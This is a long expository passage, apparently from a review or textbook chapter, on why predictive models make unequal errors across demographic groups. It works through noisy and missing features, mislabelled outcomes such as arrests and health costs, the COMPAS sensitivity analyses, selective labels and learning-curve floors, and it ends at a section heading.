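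Phelps had mostly assumed that tests were more reliable for Black workers than for white workers. Aigner and Cain found this implausible, since the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students. They also pointed out that an unreliable test doesn't necessarily lower a group's average pay. If employers hire everyone and pay them their expected productivity, the group's most able members earn too little and its least able earn too much, and the two effects cancel out. The group loses on average when employers select only from the top.

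They doubted that such models explain most discrimination in the labour market. One reason was that if unreliable tests were costing a group a lot, there would be a market for tests better suited to it.

The error rates in the table also depend on the employer knowing how reliable the test is for each applicant. Suppose instead that the groups are equal in size and a group-blind linear model applies one slope, 0.62, to everybody's test result. This discounts group A's results too much and group B's too little, so 12.5% of group B and 7.3% of group A score above 1. For the most demanding job, group B's FPR is about 6% and group A's about 1%, while both groups have FNRs above 50%. A noisy feature can therefore push a group's scores towards the average if the model can discount it, or spread them too widely if it can't.

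### Equal noise in both groups

Errors can differ between groups even if the features are equally noisy for everyone. Khani and Liang (2020) proved this for linear regression in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, under otherwise favourable conditions: unlimited training data, correctly recorded outcomes, and an outcome that depends on the true feature z in the same way in both groups. The model is given only x = z + u, where u is the noise.

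With one feature and a true slope of β, let λ be the share of the variation in x that is noise:

λ = Var(u) / (Var(z) + Var(u))

Least squares fits a slope of (1 − λ)β, so the line is too flat. It passes through the average of the whole population, and the further someone's true feature is from that average, the larger the error in their predicted outcome. People with high or low values get predictions that are too close to the average outcome.

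For groups 0 and 1, let Δμ be the difference between their means of z, ΔV the difference between their variances, and s₀ and s₁ their shares of the population. The gaps for a group-blind model are then

gap in average error = |λβΔμ|

gap in mean squared error = λ²β² × |ΔV − (s₁ − s₀)(Δμ)²|

The average error is the mean of outcome minus prediction, so it measures whether the model understates or overstates a group's outcomes. The gap in average error between two groups depends on their means. The gap in squared error depends on their variances, because a group with more variation has more people far from the average. It also depends on the means, but only if the groups differ in size, because the population average is then closer to the larger group's mean. If the groups are equally large and equally varied, the model understates one group's outcomes and overstates the other's, but their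 squared errors are the same.

In Khani and Liang's example, the outcome equals z and the noise has a variance of 1. In group A, z has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. In group B, it has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. We take group A to be twice as large as group B. The paper makes group B the larger one, but its fitted line is correct only with the sizes used here. The population average is then 2 and the fitted slope is 8/11.

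| Linear model | Average error, A / B | Mean squared error, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | −0.27 / +0.55 | 0.64 / 0.90 |
| With the group attribute | 0 / 0 | 0.34 / 0.52 |
| Separate line for each group | 0 / 0 | 0.33 / 0.50 |

If z and the noise are normally distributed, the separate lines are the optimal predictions, so the gap of 0.17 in the last row is irreducible. The wider gap of 0.26 in the first row is partly due to pooling. Noise can produce the misfit described earlier even when the true feature has the same relation to the outcome in both groups, because the recorded feature's relation to the outcome still differs between them.

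Adding the group attribute reduces the squared error of both groups, but it also makes the model treat similar people differently. For two people whose true feature is 2.5, the model with the attribute predicts, on average, 1.6 for the one in group A and 3.4 for the one in group B, each off by 0.9. This model also adapts more slowly if the groups become alike. Khani and Liang show that, in a simplified case where the group means become equal, the group-blind model's gap in average error disappears immediately. The model with the attribute has learned the old difference, so its gap shrinks only as new data make up more of its training data.

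They tested the theory by adding noise to three real datasets, or by removing features one after another, which has nearly the same effect as adding a huge amount of noise to them. They averaged the results over 100 random splits into training and test data.

| Dataset | Outcome | Groups | Difference in mean outcome, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 US communities | crime rate | race | 1.10 |
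| 20,798 law students | final grade average | race | 0.87 |
| 20,798 law students | final grade average | sex | 0.005 |
| 649 school students | final grade | sex | 0.26 |

For group-blind models, more noise widened the gap in average error in every comparison except between male and female law students, whose features and grades are similar. The gap in squared error widened for the communities and for law students of different races. White students make up 86% of the law students, and the extra error fell on the minority, as the formula predicts when groups differ in size. When the model had race as an input, noise no longer widened that gap. The noise was artificial, so these experiments support the mechanism but don't show how much of the gap in the original data comes from noise.

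### Gaps in the records

A missing value is an extreme form of noise, since the model gets no information from that feature. *Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) discusses why some groups have more gaps in their records. People may withhold information that could be used against them, staff may delete sensitive entries, and organisations may collect data less systematically about minorities. In the Adult census data, about 6% of the records lack both occupation and type of employer. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that values are missing completely at random in Adult, the COMPAS data and a dataset of Titanic passengers.

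Many analysts delete incomplete records. This removes more people from the group whose records have more gaps, and if the gaps are not random, the people who remain may differ from those removed. Audits based on the remaining records leave out the people about whom least is known. The fairness toolkits that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues reviewed either deleted incomplete records automatically or expected users to have dealt with missing values beforehand.

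The usual alternative is imputation, which replaces a missing value with a guess, such as the feature's average. The guess is often closer to the truth for the majority. Suppose that a feature x has a variance of 1 in both groups and a mean of 0 in group A and −1 in group B. Group B makes up 10% of the population, and the prediction rises by 1 for each unit of x. If x is missing at random for 10% of group A and 30% of group B, the average recorded value is −0.08. Replacing every missing value with this average adds 0.10 to group A's mean squared error and 0.55 to group B's. Using each group's own average instead would add 0.10 and 0.30. Better imputation removes the extra error caused by using the wrong average, but imputation still adds more error for group B because more of its values are missing.

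A third option is to treat "missing" as a separate category. The model can then learn which outcomes are typical when a value is missing, but it still can't distinguish between the people in that category.

The evidence on how missing values affect error gaps is indirect. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that records with missing values were usually fairer than complete ones, and they advise against discarding incomplete records. But they measured fairness as the difference between groups in the share of favourable outcomes. A smaller difference in that share doesn't mean that a model's error rates for incomplete records are more equal across groups, or that they are low.

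### Family history of cancer

Recorded medical history can also be less informative for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024), the published version of the family-history study mentioned earlier, used models to predict which of 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Of these adults, 69% were Black, and most had enrolled through community health centres. The main analysis counted participants who answered "don't know" about relatives with cancer as having no family history, which amounts to filling the gap with the most common answer.

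| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Known family history of colorectal cancer | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| "Don't know" | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Colorectal cancer within ten years | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Odds ratio for family history, adjusted for age (95% interval) | 0.98 (0.72–1.29) | 1.74 (1.25–2.38) |

Among white participants, the odds of cancer were 1.74 times as high for those with a recorded family history as for those without one. Among Black participants, a recorded history made no measurable difference. A race-blind model with the usual risk factors gave family history a single odds ratio of 1.26, which was too low for white participants and too high for Black participants. The model also understated the risk of Black participants overall and overstated that of white participants. Adding race, and letting the weight of family history vary by race, improved calibration in both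 groups. Black participants then made up 74.4% of the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%.

The AUCs hardly changed, and in the model with race they were about equal, at 0.611 for Black and 0.613 for white participants. Few people have a family history of the cancer, so this feature has little influence on how the model ranks everybody else. The study is therefore strong evidence that family history is less informative for Black participants, but it doesn't show that their cancer is harder to predict overall.

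Zink and colleagues consider underreporting of family history among Black participants an important cause. A rough calculation suggests that underreporting alone can't explain the lower odds ratio. If the true odds ratio were also 1.74 for Black participants, and everyone who answered "don't know" had a family history, counting them as "no" would lower the measured odds ratio only to about 1.65, because they would be a small minority of that category. To lower it to 1.29, the top of the interval, nearly half of the Black participants without a recorded history would have to have one. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting might contribute, and their result held up when they coded the answers differently and added controls for income, education and insurance. The relation between family history and cancer may also differ for reasons unrelated to how well family history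 was recorded.

Adding race to a medical formula doesn't always correct for poor data. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) describes a formula that raised the estimated kidney function of Black patients by about 16%, based on a conjecture about muscle mass. The higher estimates delayed diagnoses and made patients wait longer to become eligible for transplants. The formula multiplied every Black patient's result by the same factor, whereas the cancer model used outcomes to estimate how much weight to give a recorded family history in each group.

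### Thin credit files

The most detailed study of unequal information concerns US mortgages. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million people to property records and marketing data. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and defined low-income applicants as those in the lowest quarter by estimated income.

To judge a credit score, Blattner and Nelson needed to know who would have defaulted, including applicants whom lenders had rejected. Most rejected applicants had other debts, so the researchers checked whether they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. The AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants. The results were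 essentially the same when the researchers evaluated the score on equal numbers from each group.

They then tested whether better modelling would help. They trained their own logistic regressions, random forests and gradient-boosted trees on 364,979 applicants, 22.9% of them from minorities, using up to 219 variables from the credit reports. The differences in accuracy stayed virtually the same when they fitted a separate model to each group, or when they reweighted the data so that both groups counted equally. Training the separate models on equally large samples didn't make predictions for non-minority applicants much worse, which suggests that the samples were large enough. Neither pooling the groups in one model nor a shortage of examples therefore seems to be the main cause of the differences.

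The contents of the files explain more. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with only one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Its AUC was 0.82 for files without any past default and 0.72 for files with a serious one. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious default on file.

Blattner and Nelson estimated how much this matters by dividing the applicants into nine types by default history, length of file and whether they had a mortgage. They gave each type its average AUC and calculated what the gap would be if groups differed only in their mix of types. The result was 0.025 for minority applicants, or 46% of the actual gap of 0.054. For low-income applicants, the share was 53%. These figures are approximate because a group's AUC isn't simply the average of its parts' AUCs. The rest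 of the gap is concentrated among people with no earlier default. Their first default may be harder to predict because their incomes are less stable, or lenders may report it less consistently, which would cause errors in the recorded outcome.

In a separate model of lenders' decisions, the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores is 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. If scores were equally precise for both groups, the approval rate for minority applicants would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase would come from approving people whom lenders had wrongly rejected. Low-income applicants would benefit less. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including normally distributed risk and noise, and perfect competition between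 lenders.

The harm from noise also depends on where a group's scores lie relative to the cut-off. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* (2025) reports a median credit score of 743 for white people and 604 for Black people. If the cut-off is between these medians, most Black applicants score below it and most white applicants score above it. As in the hiring example, if scores stay too close to the group average, lenders would then mainly err by rejecting Black applicants who would have repaid and accepting white applicants who would not.

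Aigner and Cain expected the market to produce better tests where they were needed. In credit, the opposite can happen, because people build a credit file by borrowing. Blattner and Nelson point out that someone who can't get a loan will later have less information on file. A lender that approves such a person bears the risk, but other lenders can also use the resulting record.

### Low AUC and the value of new columns

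If less informative features are the main cause of an error gap, the AUC should be lower for the worse-served group. In the hiring example, for a job that requires above-average quality, the AUC is 0.94 in group A and 0.83 in group B. Comparing AUCs distinguishes this cause from differences in base rates, which can produce large gaps in FPR and FNR even when the AUCs are equal.

A group's AUC can also be low because its members differ less in quality, even if the features are just as accurate. Group B's reliability would also be 0.5 if its test were as precise as group A's but its members varied only a quarter as much in quality. Blattner and Nelson's lending model suggests that minority and low-income mortgage applicants have both noisier scores and less variation in underlying risk.

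A model can discount noisy features if it has the group attribute or if other features, such as the number of accounts, indicate how reliable they are. The noisier group's scores should then be bunched near that group's average. If the model can't discount the noisy features, the group's scores should be too spread out, with high scores too high and low scores too low. The commercial credit scores show signs of this second pattern. As scores rose, default rates fell less steeply for minority and low-income applicants than for others.

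More training examples wouldn't close the gap, because the error rates in the hiring example already assume that the employer knows the distributions exactly. Additional measurements of each applicant would help. If group B took four tests with independent errors and the employer used the average, reliability would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and all of group B's error rates would equal group A's. Khani and Liang similarly recommend measuring features repeatedly, so that analysts can estimate the noise and correct for it.

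Better features can offset a difference in base rates. If the score in Reich's lending model captured 80% instead of 50% of the variation in ability to repay in the group with the lower base rate, that group's FNR would fall from 91% to about 77% at the strict cut-off and from 12% to about 2% at the lenient one. Both new rates would be close to the other group's.

The new columns have to contain information the old ones lack. Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans, which traditional credit bureaus don't cover, because disadvantaged borrowers may use payday lenders more. The accuracy gap between the groups did not shrink. People who take out payday loans also tend to fall behind on their other debts, so their credit reports may already have contained much of the same information about risk.

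## The recorded outcomes are wrong more often for one group

The explanations so far assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. But the records often contain a substitute for the outcome people care about, such as an arrest instead of an offence or a diagnosis instead of a disease. If these records are wrong more often for one group, the model learns from faulty examples, and auditors then measure its errors against the same faulty records.

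### Flip rates

Two flip rates describe the errors in a group's records. Let u be the share of people with the outcome who have a record of "no", and v the share of people without the outcome who have a record of "yes". If the true base rate is p, the recorded base rate is

q = (1 − u)p + v(1 − p)

Suppose the true base rate is 30% in both groups. Group A's records are correct, but in group B 20% of the people with the outcome go unrecorded, so u = 0.2 and v = 0. Group B's recorded base rate is then 0.8 × 30% = 24%. A classifier that predicts the true outcome perfectly would produce these counts for 1,000 members of group B:

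| | Record of "yes" | Record of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction "yes" | 240 | 60 |
| Prediction "no" | 0 | 700 |

An auditor would count 60 false positives among the 760 people recorded as "no", although all 60 do have the outcome. The FPR would appear to be 7.9%, compared with 0% in group A, and the PPV would appear to be 80% instead of 100%.

The same 60 missing records can also make an unequal model look perfect. Suppose the 60 people were never diagnosed because they live far from a hospital, and nobody in group A lives that far away. If distance is among the features, a model trained on these records can learn to predict "no" for people like them. Its predictions then match every record, so its measured FPR and FNR are 0% in both groups, but its true FNR is 0% in group A and 20% in group B.

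### Random errors and errors in one direction

If the flip rates are the same for everyone in a group, someone whose true probability of the outcome is r has a recorded probability of

v + (1 − u − v)r

When errors are equally common in both directions (u = v) and affect less than half of the records, recorded probabilities move towards one half but stay on the same side of it. With enough data and a threshold of 0.5, the model makes the same predictions as it would with correct records, and only its measured errors rise. If u and v are both 10% and the true base rate is 30%, a perfect classifier has a measured FPR of 4.5% and a measured FNR of 20.6%.

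Recording errors in one direction change the predictions. If 20% of positives in group B go unrecorded and the cutoff for a "yes" is 0.5, only people in that group with a true probability above 0.625 get a "yes", since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The scores also become misleading, because a score of 0.4 means a true probability of 0.5. They can be calibrated to the records in both groups and still understate the true risk in group B.

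All this assumes that the model can distinguish group B from group A. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how much this matters by adding errors to real datasets. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes in the training data, such as a high income or no new offence, to unfavourable ones. They then trained logistic regressions and measured the FNR gap on test data with the original labels. The table also lists how well the features predict group membership (AUC).

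| Dataset | Groups | AUC for predicting the group | FNR gap, no labels changed | 20% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US communities (low violent crime) | race | 0.98 | 33 points | 39 points | 67 points |
| Adult (high income) | sex | 0.93 | 8 points | 21 points | 55 points |
| German credit (good risk) | age | 0.79 | 7 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| COMPAS (no new offence) | race | 0.69 | 17 points | 21 points | 15 points |
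| US census (employment) | race | 0.68 | 5 points | 5 points | 9 points |

The gap in false negative rates widened most where the model could infer group membership from the features, because it could learn to make unfavourable predictions only for the group with the false labels. In the COMPAS and census data, the features predict race poorly, so the false labels raised the false negative rate in both groups and the gap changed little. Measuring only the gap can therefore miss an increase in errors that affects both groups.

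In the Adult dataset, changing the labels of 20% of high-earning women widened the gap as much as leaving all women out of the training data. Ceccon and colleagues treat the original labels as correct, so their experiments measure only the effect of the errors they added.

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, avoided this problem by using synthetic data. They randomly flipped 40% of the majority's labels and between 0% and 45% of the minority's, then trained models to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates in both groups. Fewer members of the minority received the optimal prediction as the gap between the flip rates grew.

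When recorded labels are wrong more often for one group, even the optimal classifier has unequal measured error rates. If both groups have a base rate of 50%, and the labels are wrong for 40% of the majority and 10% of the minority, its predictions match the recorded labels for 60% of the majority and 90% of the minority. Equalizing the measured error rates requires making some predictions worse.

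### Health costs as a substitute for health needs

An accurate record can still measure the wrong thing. The best-known example is a commercial model that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as support from dedicated nurses. The model doesn't use race. It predicts each patient's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, on the assumption that patients with high costs have the greatest needs.

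*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. It compared the scores with the patients' later costs and health records.

The model was well calibrated for costs. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 a year, compared with $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At equal scores, they also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

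The two results are compatible because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to get, even for insured patients, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes also lead Black patients to use less of it. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore tend to underestimate Black patients' needs, so more seriously ill Black patients should fall below the cut-off.

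To isolate the effect of the outcome column, the researchers trained three new models on the same features, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of patients who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
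| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is reasonably good at finding both expensive and ill patients, so a conventional accuracy check would have given little reason to reject any of them. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Only the outcome being predicted changed, which is strong evidence that the choice of outcome caused the difference.

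The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors corrected little of the error. They could decide whether to enrol patients who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score.

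### Arrests as a record of offending

Tools such as COMPAS predict new arrests, but courts want to prevent new offences. A common concern is that police are more likely to arrest Black offenders, which would inflate their recorded rate of reoffending. This concern has support for drug offences. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people's arrest rate for drug offences is more than twice as high.

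For violent crime, the error seems to be in the opposite direction. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The difference was largest for robbery (36% versus 19%) and small for murder and rape.

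Much of the difference depends on where the crimes took place. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% in Nashville, where 57% were Black. Within each city, arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis accounts for half of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate mostly affects the records of Black offenders. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less.

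A tool like COMPAS predicts whether a person will have any arrest within a certain period, so its flip rates depend on how often people offend as well as on these figures. Suppose each offence has a 42% chance of leading to an arrest for one person and a 56% chance for another, independently of earlier offences. After one offence, their chances of having no arrest on record are 58% and 44%. After three, they are 20% and 9%. We can't calculate flip rates from the incident data, which don't identify individual offenders and so don't show how often each person offends. The data also leave out unreported crimes, and victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019.

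Risk tools often use arrests as inputs too, as part of a person's criminal history. Unequal policing can therefore add noise to the inputs as well as errors to the recorded outcome.

### How much hidden reoffending would change the COMPAS gaps

Since the flip rates are unknown, Fogliato and colleagues' 2020 paper works backwards from the measured gap to the amount of label error that would erase or reverse it. The analysis assumes that the records are correct for Black defendants and that some white defendants reoffended without an arrest. Let α be these hidden reoffenders as a share of all white defendants, and α₁ the share of all white defendants who are hidden reoffenders with a high score. Correcting the record turns α₁ of the false positives into true positives, and the other hidden reoffenders into false negatives. For white defendants, this gives

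true FPR = (FP − α₁) / (N − α)

true FNR = (FN + α − α₁) / (P + α)

true PPV = (TP + α₁) / (TP + FP)

FP, FN and TP are the shares of white defendants who are recorded false positives, false negatives and true positives. P and N are the shares with and without a recorded arrest.

If α is 12%, white defendants have the same true base rate as Black defendants, about 51%. We can then put ProPublica's counts into the formulas and vary how many of the unrecorded reoffenders had a high score.

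| | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| No hidden reoffender had a high score | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| 35% of them had a high score | 21% | 52% | 71% |
| All of them had a high score | 5% | 37% | 94% |
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |

The FPR and FNR gaps remain in every row, even though the true base rates are now equal. In the middle scenario, both gaps are wider than in the recorded data. So if unequal arrest rates were the only reason the recorded base rates differed, correcting the records would not make the error rates equal.

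Hidden reoffending among white defendants cannot narrow the FPR and FNR gaps at once, because it raises their FPR only if fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders had high scores and lowers their FNR only if more than 52% did. Erasing the FPR gap would require 29% of all white defendants to be hidden reoffenders with low scores. No amount of hidden reoffending among white defendants would erase the FNR gap. Even if every white defendant counted as a false positive had reoffended, the FNR for white defendants would be 35%, still above the 28% for Black defendants.

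Other measures are more sensitive to unrecorded reoffending. The PPVs would be equal if just 1.3% of white defendants had high scores and reoffended without an arrest, and a larger share would reverse the gap. COMPAS passes a standard test of equal calibration for the two groups, but according to Fogliato and colleagues, it would fail if 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without an arrest. They also fitted a model to sentencing data from Pennsylvania. It overestimated the risk of white offenders, but it could pass the same test if 6.9% of white reoffenders had avoided arrest.

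The method makes few assumptions about who the hidden reoffenders are, so these results depend on the most favourable or unfavourable way they could be distributed. The possible range can be very wide: with 12% hidden reoffenders, the true AUC for white defendants could be from 0.51 to 0.84, while the recorded AUC is 0.69. The analysis can rule out some explanations, but it can't establish how many hidden reoffenders there are.

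### Outcomes seen only for selected people

Sometimes an outcome isn't recorded because an earlier decision prevented it or kept anyone from seeing it. A bank doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a court doesn't learn whether a detained defendant would have reoffended. Researchers call this problem selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that evaluations then measure a model's errors only among people whose outcomes were observed.

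If analysts count everyone without an observed outcome as a "no", selective labels become errors in one direction, with some true "yes" cases recorded as "no". Suppose 30% of each group has a disease, and doctors test 90% of the ill patients in group A but only 60% of those in group B. If untested patients count as healthy, the recorded base rates are 27% in group A and 18% in group B.

Leaving out people without a recorded outcome can also hide a gap in error rates between groups. If a bank audits its loan approvals using only the applicants it approved, the data exclude every creditworthy applicant it rejected, so the FNR is 0% in every group, whatever the bank's decisions were. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves more generally that a gap of zero among accepted people doesn't imply a gap of zero among all applicants.

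The bank could use a model to fill in the missing outcomes, but this can create a false difference between groups. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in a group's estimated base rate is the group's rejection rate multiplied by the model's average error for its rejected applicants. If the model overestimates repayment among rejected applicants by 10 percentage points in both groups, and the bank rejects 50% of one group and 20% of the other, the estimated base rates are too high by 5 and 2 points. Two groups with equal true rates would then appear to differ by 3 points.

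Selection can even reverse what a model learns. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that predict heart disease from electrocardiograms (ECGs). Their mechanism doesn't depend on the type of data, and a simple example shows how it works:

1. Suppose 10% of all patients have a form of heart disease that doesn't show on an ECG, and another 30% of patients with an abnormal ECG have a form that does. The true risk is 40% with an abnormal ECG and 10% with a normal one.
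2. Doctors test everyone with an abnormal ECG. When the ECG is normal, they rely on other signs and test 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it.
3. Among tested patients with a normal ECG, 9 in every 18 have the disease, or 50%. A model trained on tested patients therefore learns that a normal ECG is more dangerous than an abnormal one.

The researchers trained three models on patients who had undergone an invasive heart examination, to predict who would need a procedure to restore blood flow. The models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77 among such patients. When the researchers used the scores to predict serious cardiac events within 30 days among untested patients, the AUCs were 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing. Predicting a different outcome probably doesn't explain this alone, because models trained only on forms of heart attack that show clearly on an ECG had AUCs of about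 0.7.

Schubert and colleagues cite earlier research in which differences in testing led to biased training labels and disparities between groups, though they do not compare demographic groups themselves. If doctors require stronger signs before testing members of one group, a normal result could become misleading for that group in particular.

### Checking against a second measure

True outcomes are rarely available, so label error can seem to explain any gap in error rates. A developer can claim that a group's false positives are unrecorded true positives, and a critic can claim that equal error rates mask errors in the records. Without evidence about the records, no measured error rate could settle the dispute.

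Sensitivity analysis limits such claims by making people state how many records would have to be wrong, and in which group. Hidden reoffending by white defendants cannot explain the COMPAS FNR gap at any flip rate, but it could easily explain the PPV gap.

A second measure of the outcome can test the claim directly. If cost had been a fair substitute for health, Black and white patients with the same score would have been about equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the Black patients were sicker, with more chronic conditions and worse laboratory results.

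The test is more reliable when the second measure doesn't share the faults of the first. Laboratory results don't depend on what a hospital charges, but a count of diagnosed conditions, like costs, depends partly on access to doctors. If Black patients are less likely to get a diagnosis when they are ill, the true difference in health is larger than the recorded one.

Criminologists can compare arrests with surveys in which people report their own offences. But Fogliato and colleagues (2021) note that these surveys mostly cover young people in particular regions, so the results may not apply to all defendants. When an outcome was never observed, experts can estimate it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' estimates of whether neurological patients would have recovered if doctors had made a different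 treatment decision. The experts may also be wrong, and their errors could differ between groups.

### When nothing in the data looks wrong

If label error is the main problem, checks that use only the dataset may not reveal it. A model that has learned the errors can have a high AUC in both groups, calibrated scores and equal error rates. Its predictions can stay stable when we retrain it, and adding examples with the same errors will only make those predictions more certain. The cost model passed the calibration check because the recorded costs were correct.

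Some label errors do leave signs in the data. When outcome records are missing at random in group B, as in the first example, the group has a lower recorded base rate but a higher measured FPR. If the groups differed only in their base rates, the group with the lower base rate would usually have the lower FPR.

Ceccon and colleagues propose a way to detect label error without outside data. They compare the AUCs within each group, and how often the model ranks a positive from each group above a negative from the other. In their experiments, the combined measure changed when they altered the labels. But noisy features can also lower a group's AUC, so a low AUC doesn't identify the cause. If the features predict which records are wrong, as distance from a hospital did in the earlier example, the model can reproduce the errors and the measure may show no difference.

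## Whether more data or a better model closes the gap

Whether more data or a better model would close an error gap depends on which of the five explanations applies. If the smaller group has too few examples, collecting more should help. If a rigid model can't fit both groups, a more flexible one should help. Neither remedy should do much about gaps that come from base rates, uninformative features or wrong records. Researchers have tested both remedies by varying the number of training examples, changing the mix of groups, adding and deleting records, and comparing types of model.

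### Learning curves and their floors

Chen and colleagues drew training sets of different sizes from the Adult census data and trained random forests to predict who earned more than $50,000. They repeated this 50 times, always keeping at least 20% of the data for testing. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between women's and men's false negative rates shrank by 40%.

To project what would happen with still more data, they fitted a curve to each group's FPR and FNR:

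error rate = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training examples, α and β describe the error that more data can remove, and δ is the floor. Fitting finds the three constants that bring the curve closest to the measured error rates. The difference between the two groups' floors is the gap that would remain with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues estimate this gap at about 4 percentage points for the FNR and 8 for the FPR. With the full dataset, the gaps had already fallen to about 6 and 8 points. If these estimates are right, unlimited data of the same kind would remove about a third of the remaining FNR gap and none of the FPR gap.

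The floors are much less certain than the 40% reduction, because very different curves can pass through the same measurements. Suppose a gap is 10 points with 1,000 examples and 6 points with 10,000. For simplicity, we fit the curve to the gap itself.

| Training examples | Gap if the floor is 0 | Gap if the floor is 4 | Gap if the floor is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3,000 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
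| 10,000 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 100,000 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the three curves differ by about half a point at most. In the Adult data, fewer than 1,200 women have high incomes, so even a false negative rate measured on all of them would be uncertain by about 3 points either way. Repeatedly splitting the data averages out some of the randomness in training, but it doesn't increase the number of high-earning women in the data.

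Chen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data where they knew the irreducible error. They got different estimates of the error floor when they extrapolated from different sample sizes, and concluded that the floor is hard to estimate accurately.

Their analysis of 13,244 book reviews has the same problem. The model predicted a reviewer's rating, from 1 to 5, from the text of the review. Its mean squared error was 0.22 for books by men and 0.36 for books by women, which received only 18% of the reviews. Chen and colleagues inferred from the fitted floors, 0.0011 and 0.0013, that the groups hardly differ in irreducible error. But floors that low would mean that a model trained on enough reviews could predict ratings to within a few hundredths of a star, which is hard to believe.

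A second experiment with the reviews is more convincing because it needs no extrapolation. Chen and colleagues kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's, so the gap depended on the mix of examples, but equal numbers didn't produce equal errors.

As the whole dataset grows, a gap can close and then reopen in the other direction if the smaller group has a lower error floor. Suppose the error is 15% + 2/√n for group A and 5% + 2/√n for group B, where n is the number of examples from that group, and group B makes up 10% of the dataset. With 1,000 examples in total, group B's error is about 3 percentage points higher than group A's. With 10,000, it is about 6 points lower.

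Chen and colleagues predicted hospital deaths from the words in 25,879 intensive care patients' clinical notes. The size of a group was a poor guide to its error. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only about 3% of patients and white patients made up about 71%. Hispanic and Black patients had very different errors even though their death rates were almost the same (10.3% and 10.9%). More training data narrowed some of the gaps. But among patients whose notes suggested cancer, error rates ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as "Other", and the learning curves suggested that more patients would not help. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed histories, but they didn't test whether these would narrow the gap.

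### Changing the mix at a fixed size

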